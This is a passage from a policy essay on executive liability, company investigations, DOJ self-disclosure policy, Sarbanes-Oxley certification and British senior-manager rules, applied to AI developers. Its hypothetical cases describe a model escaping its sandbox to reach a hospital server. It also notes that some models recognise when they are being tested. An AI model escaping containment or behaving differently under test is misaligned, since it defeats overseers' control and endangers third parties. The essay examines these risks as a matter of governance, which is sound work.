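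Under Engelmayer's ruling, a security chief could write almost anything in an internal assessment, as long as the company does not publish the opposite. That distinction is sound, but it may not reassure security chiefs much, because Brown faced two years of legal proceedings over documents that a less conscientious officer might never have written. A head of safety at an AI developer who reads the researchers' findings and approves public claims about the model could avoid the danger by correcting those claims, but might find it easier to ask the researchers for milder findings.

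### What security chiefs say in surveys

The available surveys show that security chiefs are worried about personal liability, though all the sponsors sell security products and benefit from the worry. Proofpoint surveyed 1,600 security chiefs in 16 countries in 2024, and 66 per cent were concerned about personal, financial and legal liability, up from 62 per cent a year earlier. BlackFog surveyed 400 people responsible for IT decisions in Britain and the United States, also in 2024. Seventy per cent said that stories of security chiefs being held personally liable had worsened their opinion of the job, and 34 per cent saw a "no-win" situation in which people who report failings get into trouble inside the company and those who don't are prosecuted.

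Splunk's 2025 survey, for which Oxford Economics questioned 500 security chiefs and 100 board members, bears more directly on reporting. Twenty-one per cent of the security chiefs said that someone had pressed them not to report a compliance problem, and 59 per cent said they would become whistleblowers if their company ignored its obligations. The second figure suggests that legal fear does not simply silence people. But security chiefs risk nothing by saying in a survey that they would blow the whistle, and none of the three sponsors counted internal warnings before and after the Sullivan or SolarWinds cases.

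### Rank, concealment and candour

The people who went to prison, or whom the Braunschweig court wants to imprison, were an engineer, a compliance manager and two heads of technical work. The two chief executives at VW and Audi have so far avoided prison. This gives some support to the fear that criminal risk falls on people in the middle of a company, but Winterkorn is ill, and US authorities could not reach many of the others they accused. Prosecutors do sometimes convict the people in charge. Donald Blankenship and the two executives of Gree USA had followed the problems closely enough for prosecutors to prove what they knew. These are also famous cases rather than a random sample.

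Every person convicted in the table had deceived customers or regulators, helped to do so, or let the deception continue. Nobody in the table went to prison for writing an honest warning. But honest internal documents often became evidence, sometimes against the people who had written them, and an employee may not care whether prosecutors are punishing her for a memo or only using it as evidence. For a researcher at an AI developer, the cases suggest that her memo about the sandbox is unlikely to hurt her if she then refuses to help anyone deny what it says, but could hurt her badly if she helps to write the denial.

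| Person | Rank | Charge | Role of internal messages | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| James Liang, VW | Engineer | Conspiracy | Unclear; he admitted his part | 40 months in prison |
| Oliver Schmidt, VW | US compliance manager | Conspiracy and Clean Air Act offence | Updates to managers showed that he followed the script | Seven years in prison |
| Jens Hadler, VW | Head of diesel development | Fraud | Disputed accounts of who warned whom | Four and a half years in prison, under appeal |
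| Hanno Jelden, VW | Head of drive electronics | Fraud | Disputed accounts of who warned whom | Two years and seven months in prison, under appeal |
| Former department head, VW | Middle manager | Fraud | Unclear; he had admitted the fraud to US authorities | Suspended sentence, under appeal |
| Heinz-Jakob Neusser, VW | Head of development for the VW brand | Fraud | Disputed accounts of who warned whom | Suspended sentence, under appeal |
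| Rupert Stadler, Audi | Chief executive | Fraud | His confession settled the case | Suspended sentence and €1.1 million |
| Martin Winterkorn, VW | Chief executive | Fraud | A memo in his weekend post, with no proof that he read it | No verdict; German case provisionally discontinued |
| Mark Forkner, Boeing | Chief technical pilot | Wire fraud | Chats were the core of the case | Acquittal |
| Joe Sullivan, Uber | Chief security officer | Obstruction and concealing a felony | Instructions to keep the breach secret | Three years' probation |
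| Timothy Brown, SolarWinds | Head of security | Civil securities fraud | Candid assessments contradicted public claims | Mostly dismissed, then dropped |

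## Whether employees talk to company investigators when prosecutors want names

After a serious incident, a company needs to know more than what one person noticed and chose to record in a memo, so its lawyers usually interview staff. Suppose the researcher's model broke into a hospital's server and the hospital called the FBI. The AI developer hires an outside lawyer, who schedules interviews with the researcher, the network engineer and their manager. If the lawyer can give prosecutors a full account of who did what, they may decide not to charge the company. Since 2003 the Justice Department has repeatedly changed what a company must reveal about its staff to earn such leniency, and each change altered what employees risk by answering the lawyer's questions.

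### The employee's choices in the interview

The lawyer starts with an *Upjohn* warning. He tells the researcher that he represents the company and not her, and that the company can waive its attorney-client privilege and give her answers to prosecutors. He usually also asks her not to discuss the interview with anyone.

The U.S. Supreme Court did not require this warning in the *Upjohn* case. Lawyers adopted it so that employees could not later claim that the company's lawyer also represented them. William Ruehle, the finance chief of the chip maker Broadcom, said he did not remember being warned before he talked to its lawyers in 2006 about backdated stock options. A trial judge barred prosecutors from using what he had told them. An appeals court reversed that decision in 2009 because Ruehle had known that the lawyers would pass the information to Broadcom's auditors.

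A company can help investigators find witnesses without waiving privilege. Upjohn gave the tax authorities a list of everyone its lawyers had interviewed, and agents then questioned about 25 of them.

The researcher can refuse to talk, but the company can usually dismiss her for it, because the right against self-incrimination restrains the government, not private employers. The insurance broker Marsh & McLennan dismissed two executives for refusing interviews with its lawyers during a bid-rigging investigation, and in 2016 a federal appeals court ruled against them. They lost stock and severance benefits. AI researchers often receive much of their pay in shares, so a similar dismissal could cost them far more than their salary.

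Lying to company investigators is worse for an employee than refusing to talk, because it can be a crime. Former executives of Computer Associates, a software company, pleaded guilty to obstructing justice after they lied to the company's outside lawyers, expecting the lawyers to repeat the lies to the government. But "I don't recall" is hard to disprove, and an employee who answers only what the lawyer asks has broken no law. If fear of prosecution makes employees less candid in these interviews, they probably claim not to remember or give short answers, which is much harder to count than refusals.

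### KPMG and the price of a lawyer

In January 2003 Deputy Attorney General Larry Thompson told prosecutors that, when deciding whether to charge a company, they could consider whether it had waived its privilege and whether it was protecting culpable employees, for example by paying their legal fees.

KPMG, an accounting firm under investigation for selling illegal tax shelters, had long paid legal fees for its partners and staff. After prosecutors raised the subject, it capped the fees at $400,000 a person, made them conditional on cooperation with the government, and stopped paying for anyone who was charged. Prosecutors told KPMG which people were holding back, and KPMG warned those people that they could lose their fees or their jobs. The firm avoided trial through a deferred prosecution agreement in 2005.

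In *United States v. Stein* (2006), Judge Lewis Kaplan held that the government had violated the constitutional rights of KPMG's former staff. He excluded statements that two of them had made to prosecutors under this pressure, and in 2007 he dismissed the charges against 13 defendants. An appeals court upheld the dismissal in August 2008.

The pressure on KPMG's staff got some of them to talk. But a statement someone makes to keep her job and her lawyer may be less reliable than one she volunteers, and in *Stein* the court eventually dismissed the charges against most of the defendants.

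On the day of the appeal ruling, Deputy Attorney General Mark Filip issued revised rules. Prosecutors could no longer ask companies to waive privilege or penalize them for paying their employees' legal fees. A company that disclosed relevant facts would earn cooperation credit, meaning lenient treatment in return for its help. An employee could now have a lawyer at the company's expense without hurting the company's position, but the facts she supplied could still reach prosecutors.

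### Leniency in exchange for names

According to Gerger, the Justice Department's next policy change came after years of criticism that it had gone easy on individuals over the mortgage crisis. Sally Yates, then deputy attorney general, told prosecutors in *Individual Accountability for Corporate Wrongdoing* (2015) to give a company no cooperation credit unless it identified everyone involved in the misconduct, whatever their seniority, and handed over all the relevant facts about them. She also denied credit to any company that "declines to learn of such facts". Leslie Caldwell, a senior colleague quoted by the law firm Mintz, said that internal investigations could not conclude that the company was liable without identifying who had committed the crime.

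Ropes & Gray (2016), another law firm, thought much of this resembled earlier guidance, but the all-or-nothing condition was new. Before 2015, a company's lawyer could sometimes earn credit by describing what had gone wrong in a department. Afterwards, to earn any, the lawyer had to find out in each interview who had done what, and an employee who understood the policy could expect the lawyer to write down her name.

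Yates wrote that senior executives may be insulated from daily work, which makes it hard to prove what they knew, and that focusing on individuals early would encourage employees to give information against people above them. Supporters of the leverage argument hope for something similar. However, an employee who wants leniency has to go to the government through her own lawyer, and she gains nothing by telling the company's lawyer first. The policy could therefore make employees more forthcoming with prosecutors but less forthcoming with the people who could fix the problem quickly.

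In November 2018 Deputy Attorney General Rod Rosenstein relaxed the rule so that companies had to identify only people *substantially* involved in a crime or responsible for it. That gave some comfort to a junior engineer with a minor role, provided the company's lawyers agreed that her role was minor. In October 2021 Lisa Monaco, who then held the same post, restored the earlier requirement (Warin, Chan and colleagues, 2024, *Self-Reporting to the Authorities and Other Disclosure Obligations*).

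Monaco's second memo, in September 2022, pressed companies to produce evidence about individuals quickly and gave them more reason to report their own misconduct. Covington's *DOJ Issues New Voluntary Self-Disclosure Policies* (2023) explains that every part of the Justice Department that prosecutes corporate crime had to adopt a policy of not seeking a guilty plea from a company that reported itself, cooperated fully and remedied the misconduct, unless there were aggravating factors.

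### The policy in late 2026

In May 2025 the Justice Department's Criminal Division committed to not prosecuting companies that reported themselves, cooperated and fixed the problem, if there were no aggravating circumstances. Previously, there had been only a presumption that it would decline to prosecute them. Companies still had to identify everyone involved. The *Criminal Division Corporate Enforcement and Voluntary Self-Disclosure Policy* also required them to attribute facts "to specific sources rather than a general narrative", update prosecutors during their own investigations, and discipline the employees they identified as responsible.

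On 10 March 2026 the Justice Department extended a very similar policy to all its criminal cases except antitrust. Deputy Attorney General Todd Blanche said in the announcement that companies would come forward "so that we may hold accountable the individual wrongdoers", according to the department's *Department of Justice Releases First-Ever Corporate Enforcement Policy for All Criminal Cases*. Beveridge & Diamond's *Department of Justice Issues First Department-Wide Corporate Criminal Enforcement and Voluntary Self-Disclosure* notes that the new policy kept the demand that companies attribute facts to named sources. The policy remained in force in the autumn. MLex's *New US DOJ Fraud Division gets marching orders for corporate investigations* reports that a memo told prosecutors in the department's new Fraud Division to follow the department's broader policies on companies.

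An AI developer could save a great deal of money by persuading an engineer to explain what she did and then telling prosecutors. Suppose federal sentencing guidelines suggest a fine of at least $40 million. If the developer meets every condition, it pays no fine, though it must give up any profit from the crime and compensate victims. If it cooperates fully but reported too late, or there were aggravating factors, the fine falls by 50 to 75 per cent, to between $10 million and $20 million, and the developer normally avoids prosecution. If it does not cooperate fully, it pays at least $20 million and may face trial.

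A&O Shearman's *US DOJ releases new uniform corporate enforcement policy* points out that the policy covers only companies, so its leniency does not extend to the engineer. She keeps her right not to answer the government's questions, and the company can earn credit without waiving its privilege. But the company's lawyers can tell prosecutors which engineer opened the outbound connection and on which evening without disclosing what she said in her interview.

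### When prosecutors steer the interviews

An employee has a stronger claim to protection if the government was really running the company's investigation. In *Garrity v. New Jersey* (1967), the Supreme Court held that prosecutors could not use statements that police officers had made under threat of losing their jobs. Those officers worked for the state, but *United States v. Connolly* (2019) raised the question of when a private employer's threat counts as the government's.

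Gavin Black was a trader at Deutsche Bank, which the authorities suspected of rigging Libor, a benchmark interest rate. The bank's outside lawyers interviewed him several times, and he would have lost his job if he had refused. Judge Colleen McMahon found that the authorities had told the lawyers whom to interview and how, and had in effect "outsourced" their investigation to the bank, so she treated his statements as compelled by the government. But she left his conviction in place because prosecutors had not made unconstitutional use of the statements against him. An appeals court overturned the conviction in 2022 because the evidence did not show that the bank's rate submissions were false.

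The Criminal Division's 2025 policy keeps prosecutors within the limits of that ruling. They may ask a company to postpone an interview for a limited time to avoid interfering with their own work, but they may not direct the company's investigation. Prosecutors still get most of the benefit of the company's interviews, while employees get little protection under *Connolly*. A company that questions its staff on its own initiative in the hope of leniency is acting privately, even if everyone present knows the answers will go to prosecutors. The researcher is likely to be least protected in the first few days, before any prosecutor is involved.

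### Paying for tips, and the 120 days

In August 2024 the Justice Department began a three-year pilot programme that pays people who report certain corporate crimes. Awards are available only if the company forfeits more than $1 million, and can reach 30 per cent of the first $100 million forfeited. The programme originally covered crimes by financial institutions, fraud against private health insurers, and bribery. In May 2025 the department added other crimes, including customs fraud, sanctions offences and fraud in government contracts.

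Under a rule linked to the programme, if an employee reports a crime to her company and then to the department, the company can still avoid prosecution by reporting itself within 120 days of her internal report, even if she reached the department before it did. Suppose she tells the company's compliance office on 1 March that managers lied to a government customer about the security of a model, and tells the department on 1 April. The company has until 29 June to report itself. Since March 2026 it must also report "as soon as reasonably practicable", according to Cleary Gottlieb's *DOJ Releases First Department-Wide Corporate Enforcement Policy* (2026), so it might lose the benefit if it waits until 28 June. The employee loses nothing by telling the company first, because the department treats her tip as though she had sent it on 1 March, provided she sends it within 120 days of that date.

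This helps an internal report get attention. The compliance office doesn't know whether she has gone to the department, so it has to assume that timing matters. A manager who delays acting on her report may cost the company its best chance of avoiding prosecution, and the company's lawyers have good reason to tell him so. But an executive whom the company would have to name still has a personal reason to delay.

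The programme would rarely reward someone for reporting danger alone. Its list of crimes does not include a leaking sandbox, for example. Awards also come out of money the company forfeits, and there is little to forfeit if the failure earned the company nothing. A researcher would need to report a lie to a customer or a similar offence, much as she would under the whistleblower rules for listed companies.

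On 20 October 2026 the department added a smaller programme that pays between $10,000 and $30,000 once prosecutors file charges, without waiting for a conviction. National Law Review's *DOJ Raises the Stakes* explains that the programme covers only health-care fraud and fraud on certain government programmes, and generally excludes anyone who meaningfully took part in the crime. That exclusion is reasonable in a fraud case, but if it were applied to a containment failure, it might shut out the engineer who set up the sandbox and knows most about why it failed.

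### Whether candour fell after 2015

Defence lawyers commonly predicted that the Yates memo would lead more employees to demand their own lawyers before speaking, and some to refuse to speak at all. Within two weeks of the memo, Global Compliance News' *Recent U.S. Department of Justice Memorandum* (2015) warned of "unintended consequences". The lawyers knew these interviews well, but they also represented companies that would have preferred a gentler rule, and they made the prediction before there was any evidence of the memo's effects.

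Nobody seems to have published data on whether employees became less forthcoming with company investigators after September 2015. A researcher would need to know how often employees refused interviews or asked for a lawyer before and after that date, and ideally how much the others disclosed. Law firms have that information in privileged files. Surveys of how worried lawyers or executives feel would not show whether this happened.

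Public counts of prosecutions don't show whether employees talk to company investigators. Brandon Garrett, a law professor, found that prosecutors had charged individuals in about a third of the 306 cases that they settled with companies through deferred prosecution or non-prosecution agreements between 2001 and 2014. That gives a baseline from before the Yates memo. Federal white-collar prosecutions as a whole kept falling for several years after the memo, according to Syracuse University's TRAC project, which collects the government's figures. The decline had begun well before 2015, however. Prosecutions might have fallen after the memo because employees hid evidence or because prosecutors moved to other work, and most white-collar cases involve no internal investigation by a company.

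When Rosenstein relaxed the rule in 2018, he said that prosecutors had not always enforced it strictly because doing so would have delayed settlements and wasted resources. Silent witnesses were not his main concern. Because prosecutors applied the rule unevenly, it was also a weaker test of the prediction than the memo's wording suggests. Employees may have become less candid after 2015, but the evidence doesn't show that they did.

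### The first days after a containment failure

A company lawyer investigating an incident at an AI developer needs answers quickly. Logs can show when a model reached a hospital's server, but they may not show why the network engineer left a connection open, whether anyone approved it, or which other machines he set up the same way from memory. If he hires a lawyer who tells him to say nothing for three days, several other tests could run in sandboxes with the same open connection.

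Software companies often write a "blameless" review after an outage, which describes what failed without naming anyone, so that engineers will speak freely. A developer that wants full cooperation credit from prosecutors must be able to name the people involved afterwards. It can still hold the review first without lawyers, but then no privilege covers the review, and prosecutors can demand it. It could instead run the review through its lawyers, but fewer engineers would see the result.

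Time pressure also makes first accounts risky for the people named in them. *Once You've Decided To Self-Disclose, Here's How To Do It Right*, by former federal prosecutors Farrell and Rybarczyk, describes the pressure on companies to report before they have finished investigating. An engineer may at first look careless for leaving a connection open. A week later the company's lawyers may find that his manager told him to, but by then prosecutors have had his name for days.

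Developers must also tell the states about some incidents, within 15 days under SB 53 and 72 hours under the RAISE Act. Reporting only to a state normally earns no credit under the federal policy, according to ArentFox Schiff's *DOJ Announces Corporate Enforcement and Voluntary Self-Disclosure Policy for All Criminal Cases*. To get credit, a developer that thinks a federal crime may have occurred must also report to the Justice Department and name the people involved. If prosecutors then ask it to delay interviewing the network engineer, it should tell them immediately which questions it needs answered to fix the fault, because a limited delay is harmless in most fraud cases but not when the fault affects every test machine.

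At present, an AI developer often has little need for this leniency, because an unintended escape is probably not a federal crime. If the AI Agent Accountability Act became law, a developer charged over poor safeguards could try to avoid prosecution by identifying everyone involved. Even if Congress rewrote the bill so that only executives could go to prison, the company would still have to tell prosecutors, in order to get leniency, which engineers were involved and what each had done. An engineer might be in no danger, but the first lawyer he meets would work for the company, and he would have to trust a lawyer's reading of the statute to know he was safe.

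The developer can reduce an employee's fear somewhat. It can pay for an independent lawyer on the first morning, which prosecutors have not counted against companies since 2008, and promise in writing not to punish honest mistakes that staff disclose within, say, 48 hours. Only the government can promise not to prosecute him. In April 2024 the Criminal Division began a pilot program that offered non-prosecution agreements to people who volunteered new information about certain corporate crimes in which they had taken part. It excluded chief executives, finance chiefs and anyone who had led the criminal scheme. The program closely matches what people who want executives exposed and their staff protected would ask for, but its list of crimes, like the one for whistleblower awards, did not include letting a model escape.

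## What happens when executives must sign for what they know

Leniency and award programmes encourage people to speak after something has gone wrong. Since 2002 the United States has required the heads of listed companies to certify their companies' accounts every quarter, under threat of prison, whether or not anything has gone wrong. Since 2016 Britain has held senior bankers personally responsible for named parts of their banks. Neither law was written for AI, but together they are the closest thing to a direct test of whether executives hear more bad news from inside their companies when they are personally exposed.

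### What the chief executive signs

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act requires two certificates from the chief executive and the finance chief. In the first, under section 302, each officer states that she has reviewed the company's report and that, as far as she knows, it contains no material falsehood. She must also state that she has designed internal controls (the company's checks on its own reporting) so that, in the words of the U.S. Code, material information "is made known to such officers by others". Finally, she states that she has told the auditors and the board's audit committee about serious weaknesses in those controls and about any fraud, however small, by managers or by staff with a significant role in the controls.

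Section 906 allows up to 10 years in prison and a $1 million fine for a knowingly false certificate, and up to 20 years and $5 million for a wilful one, according to the U.S. Code. Both offences require knowledge that the report is wrong, so an executive who signs a false report in honest ignorance commits no crime under the section. In American criminal law, "wilfully" usually means that the person also knew she was acting unlawfully.

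Section 302 partly makes up for this. Even a chief executive who is told nothing has signed a statement that she set up a way for people to inform her. But if that system turns out to be useless, she would normally face a civil case from the SEC rather than prison.

A listed company files four of these reports a year with two signatures on each, so American executives sign tens of thousands of certificates annually. There seems to be no official count of convictions for signing false ones, but there have been few. Prosecutors have usually added the charge to older fraud charges that they had to prove anyway.

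### A divisional manager is asked to sign

No chief executive can check a large company's accounts herself. FindLaw's *Please Sign Here*, a guide for executives, says she should be able to give a basis for believing each statement in the report. The act does not require sub-certification, but many companies use it to provide that basis. Subordinates sign statements first, and the executive relies on them when she signs her own.

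In an invented example, a manufacturer's quarter ends on 30 September. In early October the finance department sends the head of its Ohio division a one-page letter to sign. It states that her division's figures are complete, that she knows of no fraud, and that she has reported every weakness she knows of in the controls. The bottom of the page has space for exceptions. Before signing, she asks her accountant and her sales manager to sign similar letters. The sales manager writes in his that he privately promised a customer it could return $4 million of machinery in January, so the division may have counted the sale too early.

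If she copies the promise into her own letter as an exception, a committee of finance staff and lawyers will decide whether to correct the accounts, and the chief executive will probably hear about it. She could instead persuade the sales manager to withdraw his note, and then sign a clean letter herself. If she refused to sign at all, head office would phone.

Before the company used these letters, she could have kept quiet about the $4 million without saying anything false. Now she must either report it or sign a letter she knows is false, and if the false information reaches the published accounts, she may face fraud charges. Supporters of personal exposure hope that pressure on one person at the top will reach everyone below that person in this way.

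The letters also protect the person who collects them. If 60 managers sign clean letters and the accounts later prove false, the chief executive can show a jury the letters as grounds for having believed the accounts. Alison Frankel, a legal columnist at Reuters, suggested in 2012 that layers of sub-certification helped explain why so few chief executives had faced charges under the act. A manager given a day to answer and a form worded "to the best of my knowledge" may also sign without checking with anyone. Companies keep these letters private, and nobody seems to have compared what managers disclosed before and after their companies introduced them.

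### HealthSouth

HealthSouth, an Alabama chain of rehabilitation hospitals, had invented about $2.7 billion in profits since the 1990s. Its finance staff knew because they made the false entries. When the new certificates first fell due, in August 2002, the finance chief, Weston Smith, balked, and he later testified that he had wanted to resign rather than sign. But he signed and moved to another job in the company. In March 2003, with the next annual report almost due, he confessed to federal prosecutors. William Owens, who had been finance chief before Smith, then wore a hidden microphone to meetings with the chief executive, Richard Scrushy.

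Fifteen former HealthSouth executives and staff pleaded guilty, including all five of its past finance chiefs, who testified against Scrushy. He was the first chief executive to stand trial for false certification under the act. His lawyers argued that the finance chiefs had run the fraud and hidden it from him, and in June 2005 the jury acquitted him on all 36 counts. Smith went to prison for 27 months and Owens received five years. Scrushy later went to prison for bribing Alabama's governor.

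The certificate evidently frightened Smith, who had to sign for figures he knew were false. He still took seven months to confess, and by then the SEC had begun investigating Scrushy's share sales, which may have hurried him. If the finance chiefs told the truth, Scrushy already knew about the fraud, and the certificate led to prosecutors learning of it too. If Scrushy told the truth, five successive finance chiefs had hidden the fraud from him, and the threat of prison had not made him find out. At an AI developer, the head of safety would be in much the same position as Smith, close to the facts and required to sign.

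### Whether certification improved the accounts

The best opportunity to measure the effect of certification separately from the rest of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act came a month before Congress passed it. In June 2002 the SEC ordered the heads of 947 large companies to swear that their recent accounts were accurate, most by 14 August. If investors thought the oath was exposing bad news, shares in companies whose heads signed should have risen.

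Beverly Hirtle, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, found that bank share prices rose by roughly 0.3 to 0.6 per cent when chief executives certified their financial statements (*Stock Market Reaction to Financial Statement Certification by Bank Holding Company CEOs*, 2006). Chang and colleagues (2006), in *CEOs'/CFOs' Swearing by the Numbers*, also found gains in a broader sample. But Bhattacharya, Groznik and Haslem (2007), in *Is CEO Certification of Earnings Numbers Value-Relevant?*, found that the market hardly reacted. Any effect was small, and share prices reflect only what investors believed. A chief executive could reassure investors by signing without asking her staff any new questions.

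Studies of the accounts themselves are more encouraging but harder to interpret. Cohen, Dey and Lys (2008), in *Real and Accrual-Based Earnings Management in the Pre- and Post-Sarbanes-Oxley Periods*, examined American companies from 1987 to 2005. Managers increasingly used accounting estimates to inflate profits, for example by understating bad debts, until 2002, and did so less afterwards. But they then made more use of business decisions that raised reported profits, such as postponing research or discounting goods to bring sales forward, and an executive can truthfully sign for accounts that include such decisions.

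We can't credit the certificate with the improvement, because the act also changed the rules for auditors, audit committees and internal controls, and the collapse of Enron had caused widespread alarm. In *SOX after Ten Years*, Coates and Srinivasan (2014) reviewed more than 120 studies and stressed that the act's effects are hard to measure because most listed companies became subject to it at about the same time.

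Research on control weaknesses bears more directly on candour. Section 302 required companies to certify their controls about two years before section 404, a separate and much more expensive provision, required an outside audit of them. Ashbaugh-Skaife, Collins and Kinney (2007) studied the weaknesses that companies disclosed in between. Disclosure was more common at companies with complicated or recently reorganised businesses, which would be expected to have more weaknesses, but also at companies with stronger incentives to find and report them, such as those with large institutional shareholders. As with drug errors in Amy Edmondson's hospital units, the number of reported problems reflected willingness to report as well as how many problems there were.

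Rice and Weber (2012) studied companies that, after the audits began, had to correct their accounts because of weak controls. Only about a third had admitted the weakness at the time, even though their executives had signed certificates throughout. In *Does SOX 404 Have Teeth?* (2015), Rice, Weber and Wu found that lawsuits and management dismissals were, if anything, more common at companies that had reported their weaknesses before the correction than at those that had not. One explanation is that an executive who has publicly admitted a weakness cannot later say she was unaware of it. If so, executives had good reason not to look too closely before signing, as opponents of personal exposure would predict. But the 2015 study covers civil suits and lost jobs, and executives might behave differently if prison were a realistic prospect.

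### Named responsibilities in British banks

After the 2008 financial crisis, a parliamentary commission complained that senior bankers had escaped blame by "claiming ignorance or hiding behind collective decision-making". The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), part of the Bank of England, quotes this in its *Evaluation of the Senior Managers and Certification Regime* (2020) as the reason for the rules Britain adopted in 2016. The PRA runs them jointly with the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA).

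Each senior manager has a statement of responsibilities setting out what she answers for. The bank also maps its whole management so that every important task has an owner. For example, one person must answer for the bank's whistleblowing arrangements. Regulators can fine or ban a senior manager if the bank breaks a rule in her area and she did not take the steps reasonably expected of someone in her position. Parliament first planned to make her prove that she had taken those steps, but it changed the law before that requirement took effect, so the regulators must prove that she hadn't.

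"Nobody told me" is a poor defence to this duty if a reasonable manager would have asked. It is a much better defence to the separate criminal offence, which carries up to seven years in prison. A senior manager of a bank commits that offence if she takes, or does not try to stop, a decision that causes the bank to fail, while aware that it might. Her conduct must also fall far below what could reasonably be expected of her. A risk analyst's memo could prove that she knew of the risk. Nobody appears to have been prosecuted for this offence.

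| Rule | Position of an executive whom nobody told | Heaviest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| US, section 906 certificate | Normally no crime | 20 years in prison |
| US, section 302 certificate | Possible civil case over the controls that should have informed her | Normally fines and a ban |
| UK, reasonable steps | Exposed if she should have asked | A fine and a ban |
| UK, causing a bank to fail | No crime unless she knew of the risk some other way | Seven years in prison |

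### When a signed assurance was not enough

In April 2018 TSB, a British bank, moved about five million customers to a new computer system, and many could not get into their accounts for days. Its chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, had obtained a letter from the main supplier saying it was ready. In 2023 the PRA fined him £81,620 because it thought he should have questioned the letter, which relied partly on what the supplier expected its subcontractors to do. An American chief executive with a clean letter from Ohio has evidence that she didn't know about the $4 million, but under the British rule she would also have to question the letter.

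Cases like Abarca's are rare. MoneyAge's *Only 34 FCA investigations made in four and a half years* reports that by September 2020 the FCA had closed 11 of its investigations without action and imposed one fine. In the best-known early case, the two regulators fined Jes Staley, the chief executive of Barclays, £642,430 in 2018 for his response to a warning. He had tried to find out who wrote an anonymous letter criticising a colleague he had recruited. Mondaq's *The King's Speech* (2026) says there have been no cases under the duty that makes managers answer for breaches in their area. Abarca was fined for breaking a conduct rule with a similar test.

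### What bankers told their regulator

The PRA surveyed 140 banks and insurers for its 2020 evaluation, and 120 replied. Of the senior managers who answered, 94 per cent said the regime had improved behaviour in the industry. The PRA itself urged caution about what regulated companies tell their regulator. Reid pointed out in *Evaluating the outcomes of SMCR* that the sample covered less than a tenth of the institutions the PRA supervised.

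Of the companies, 94 per cent said that handovers between senior staff had improved, but only 61 per cent said the same of misconduct reporting and 47 per cent of whistleblowing procedures. The regime seems to have helped most where executives must write down what they are passing to their successors, and less with reports from staff below them. Even the favourable answers are about procedures, and a bank can rewrite its whistleblowing policy without receiving any more reports.

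Most companies (93 per cent) thought decisions were being made at the right level, and the rest saw a tendency to pass them too far up. This is mild evidence against the fear that a personal duty would overwhelm executives with trivial matters. But half the companies said the industry had become more risk-averse, and some blamed uncertainty about how much documentation the regulators expected. This suggests managers were writing things down at least partly to protect themselves.

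Companies must tell the regulators when they discipline someone for breaking the conduct rules. In about four and a half years, the Prudential Regulation Authority received 16 such reports about senior managers, who held some 7,850 posts, and 104 about the next tier of staff. It called the numbers modest. They may be low because bankers behaved well, or because companies preferred to handle misconduct without creating an official record.

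In an independent survey by the Banking Standards Board, the share of bank employees who agreed that senior leaders took responsibility, especially when things went wrong, rose from 58 per cent in 2016 to 66 per cent in 2019. The mix of employees also changed in those years, which may explain part of the rise. The question did not cover whether leaders heard about problems before things went wrong.

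### Less paper, and a duty to hear

British regulators have since tried to cut the paperwork. Since April 2026 companies have had up to six months to submit updated statements of responsibilities, according to the Prudential Regulation Authority's *PS12/26* (2026). In October the regulators proposed much larger cuts. Lewis Silkin's *SM&CR Overhaul Gathers Pace* (2026) says the FCA would stop requiring companies to submit updated statements and maps, and would abolish the annual certificates in which companies vouch for the fitness of less senior staff. The Legal 500's *Regulators Announce A Sea Change For SMCR* (2026) adds that companies would report fewer breaches by most staff below senior manager level, and that the regulators expect savings of about £2 billion over ten years. The consultation runs until 22 January 2027.

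These proposals suggest that the regime produced more paperwork than it needed, though most of it concerned appointments and job descriptions rather than warnings. The regulators accept that a lighter burden may bring more risk, according to National Law Review's *UK FCA and PRA Consult on Further Reforms to Senior Managers*.

One small change in April went the other way, and it bears more directly on upward reporting than anything else in the regime. Travers Smith's *Reform Of The SMCR* explains that a senior manager could now break the conduct rules by failing to take reasonable steps to make staff report internally anything that the company must tell the FCA. A manager who makes clear that she would rather not hear such things would therefore risk a penalty even if no memo reached her. It is too early to know whether the change will lead to more reports.

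The evidence from both countries suggests that signing makes executives set up procedures for being told about problems, and gives people who would otherwise have to lie in writing a reason to speak. There is much less evidence that it makes executives look for problems nobody has mentioned, and the letters and statements also help them defend themselves. The British duty gives managers more reason to ask questions than the American crime does, but regulators have rarely enforced it, so its effect on candour remains largely untested.

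### A safety certificate for an AI developer

A safety certificate could combine parts of Sarbanes-Oxley and the British regime. Each quarter, the chief executive of an AI developer might sign a statement that she has read a list of every time a model reached a system it was not meant to reach, that the head of each testing team has signed the list as complete, and that she has given it to the board and an outside evaluator. The fixed dates, the disclosure to outsiders and prison for a knowing lie would come from Sarbanes-Oxley. The British regime would add a named owner for each test environment and a duty to take reasonable steps to find out. Without that duty, the chief executive would be safest if her staff kept the list short.

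It would be much harder for an executive to certify that the company's models are safe than to certify its accounts. An accountant can compare recorded sales with invoices and bank statements under shared rules, and an outside auditor can repeat the work. A claim that models will stay in their sandboxes is a prediction, which even a thousand clean tests can't prove. The tests may also mislead, since some models can recognise when they are being tested, as Volkswagen's emissions software could. Auditors often start by treating an error of about 5 per cent of pre-tax profit as significant, but engineers have no agreed threshold for deciding whether a stray request to an unknown server was a glitch or an escape.

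If a law required executives to certify safety in general, lawyers would qualify the statement until it meant very little. A list of incidents, tests and unrepaired faults is easier to check against the logs, and an executive who signs a false one is easier to convict. But the findings of Rice, Weber and Wu suggest that if an honest list makes the executive easier to sue or prosecute after an accident, she will want to keep it short. The law would therefore need to count prompt disclosure and repair in her favour.

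The researcher who found the model outside its sandbox would probably have to sign as well. She would then have a formal occasion every quarter to report the escape, and her manager would find it awkward to shorten her account to "containment anomaly, patched" above her signature. She would also be at legal risk if she left something out, including her own mistakes. Legislators could reduce that risk by punishing only deliberate omissions and barring prosecutors from using what she listed against her, as California's section 387 does for managers who notify the state of a danger.

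## What whistleblower law after Sarbanes-Oxley and Dodd-Frank achieved

Even if prosecutors could not use the researcher's list of incidents against her, her manager could still dismiss her for writing it. Sherron Watkins, a vice president at the energy company Enron, ran that risk in August 2001, when she warned its chairman, Kenneth Lay, that Enron might "implode in a wave of accounting scandals". Lay had a law firm look into her concerns, and within days a lawyer at the same firm advised Enron that Texas law did not protect corporate whistleblowers. Enron kept Watkins on. The company collapsed that December.

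Congress responded with employee protections in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. After the financial crisis, it added cash awards in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010. Companies predicted the awards would tempt staff to take concerns to the government instead of to their managers.

### A route to the board, a claim for lost pay and a crime

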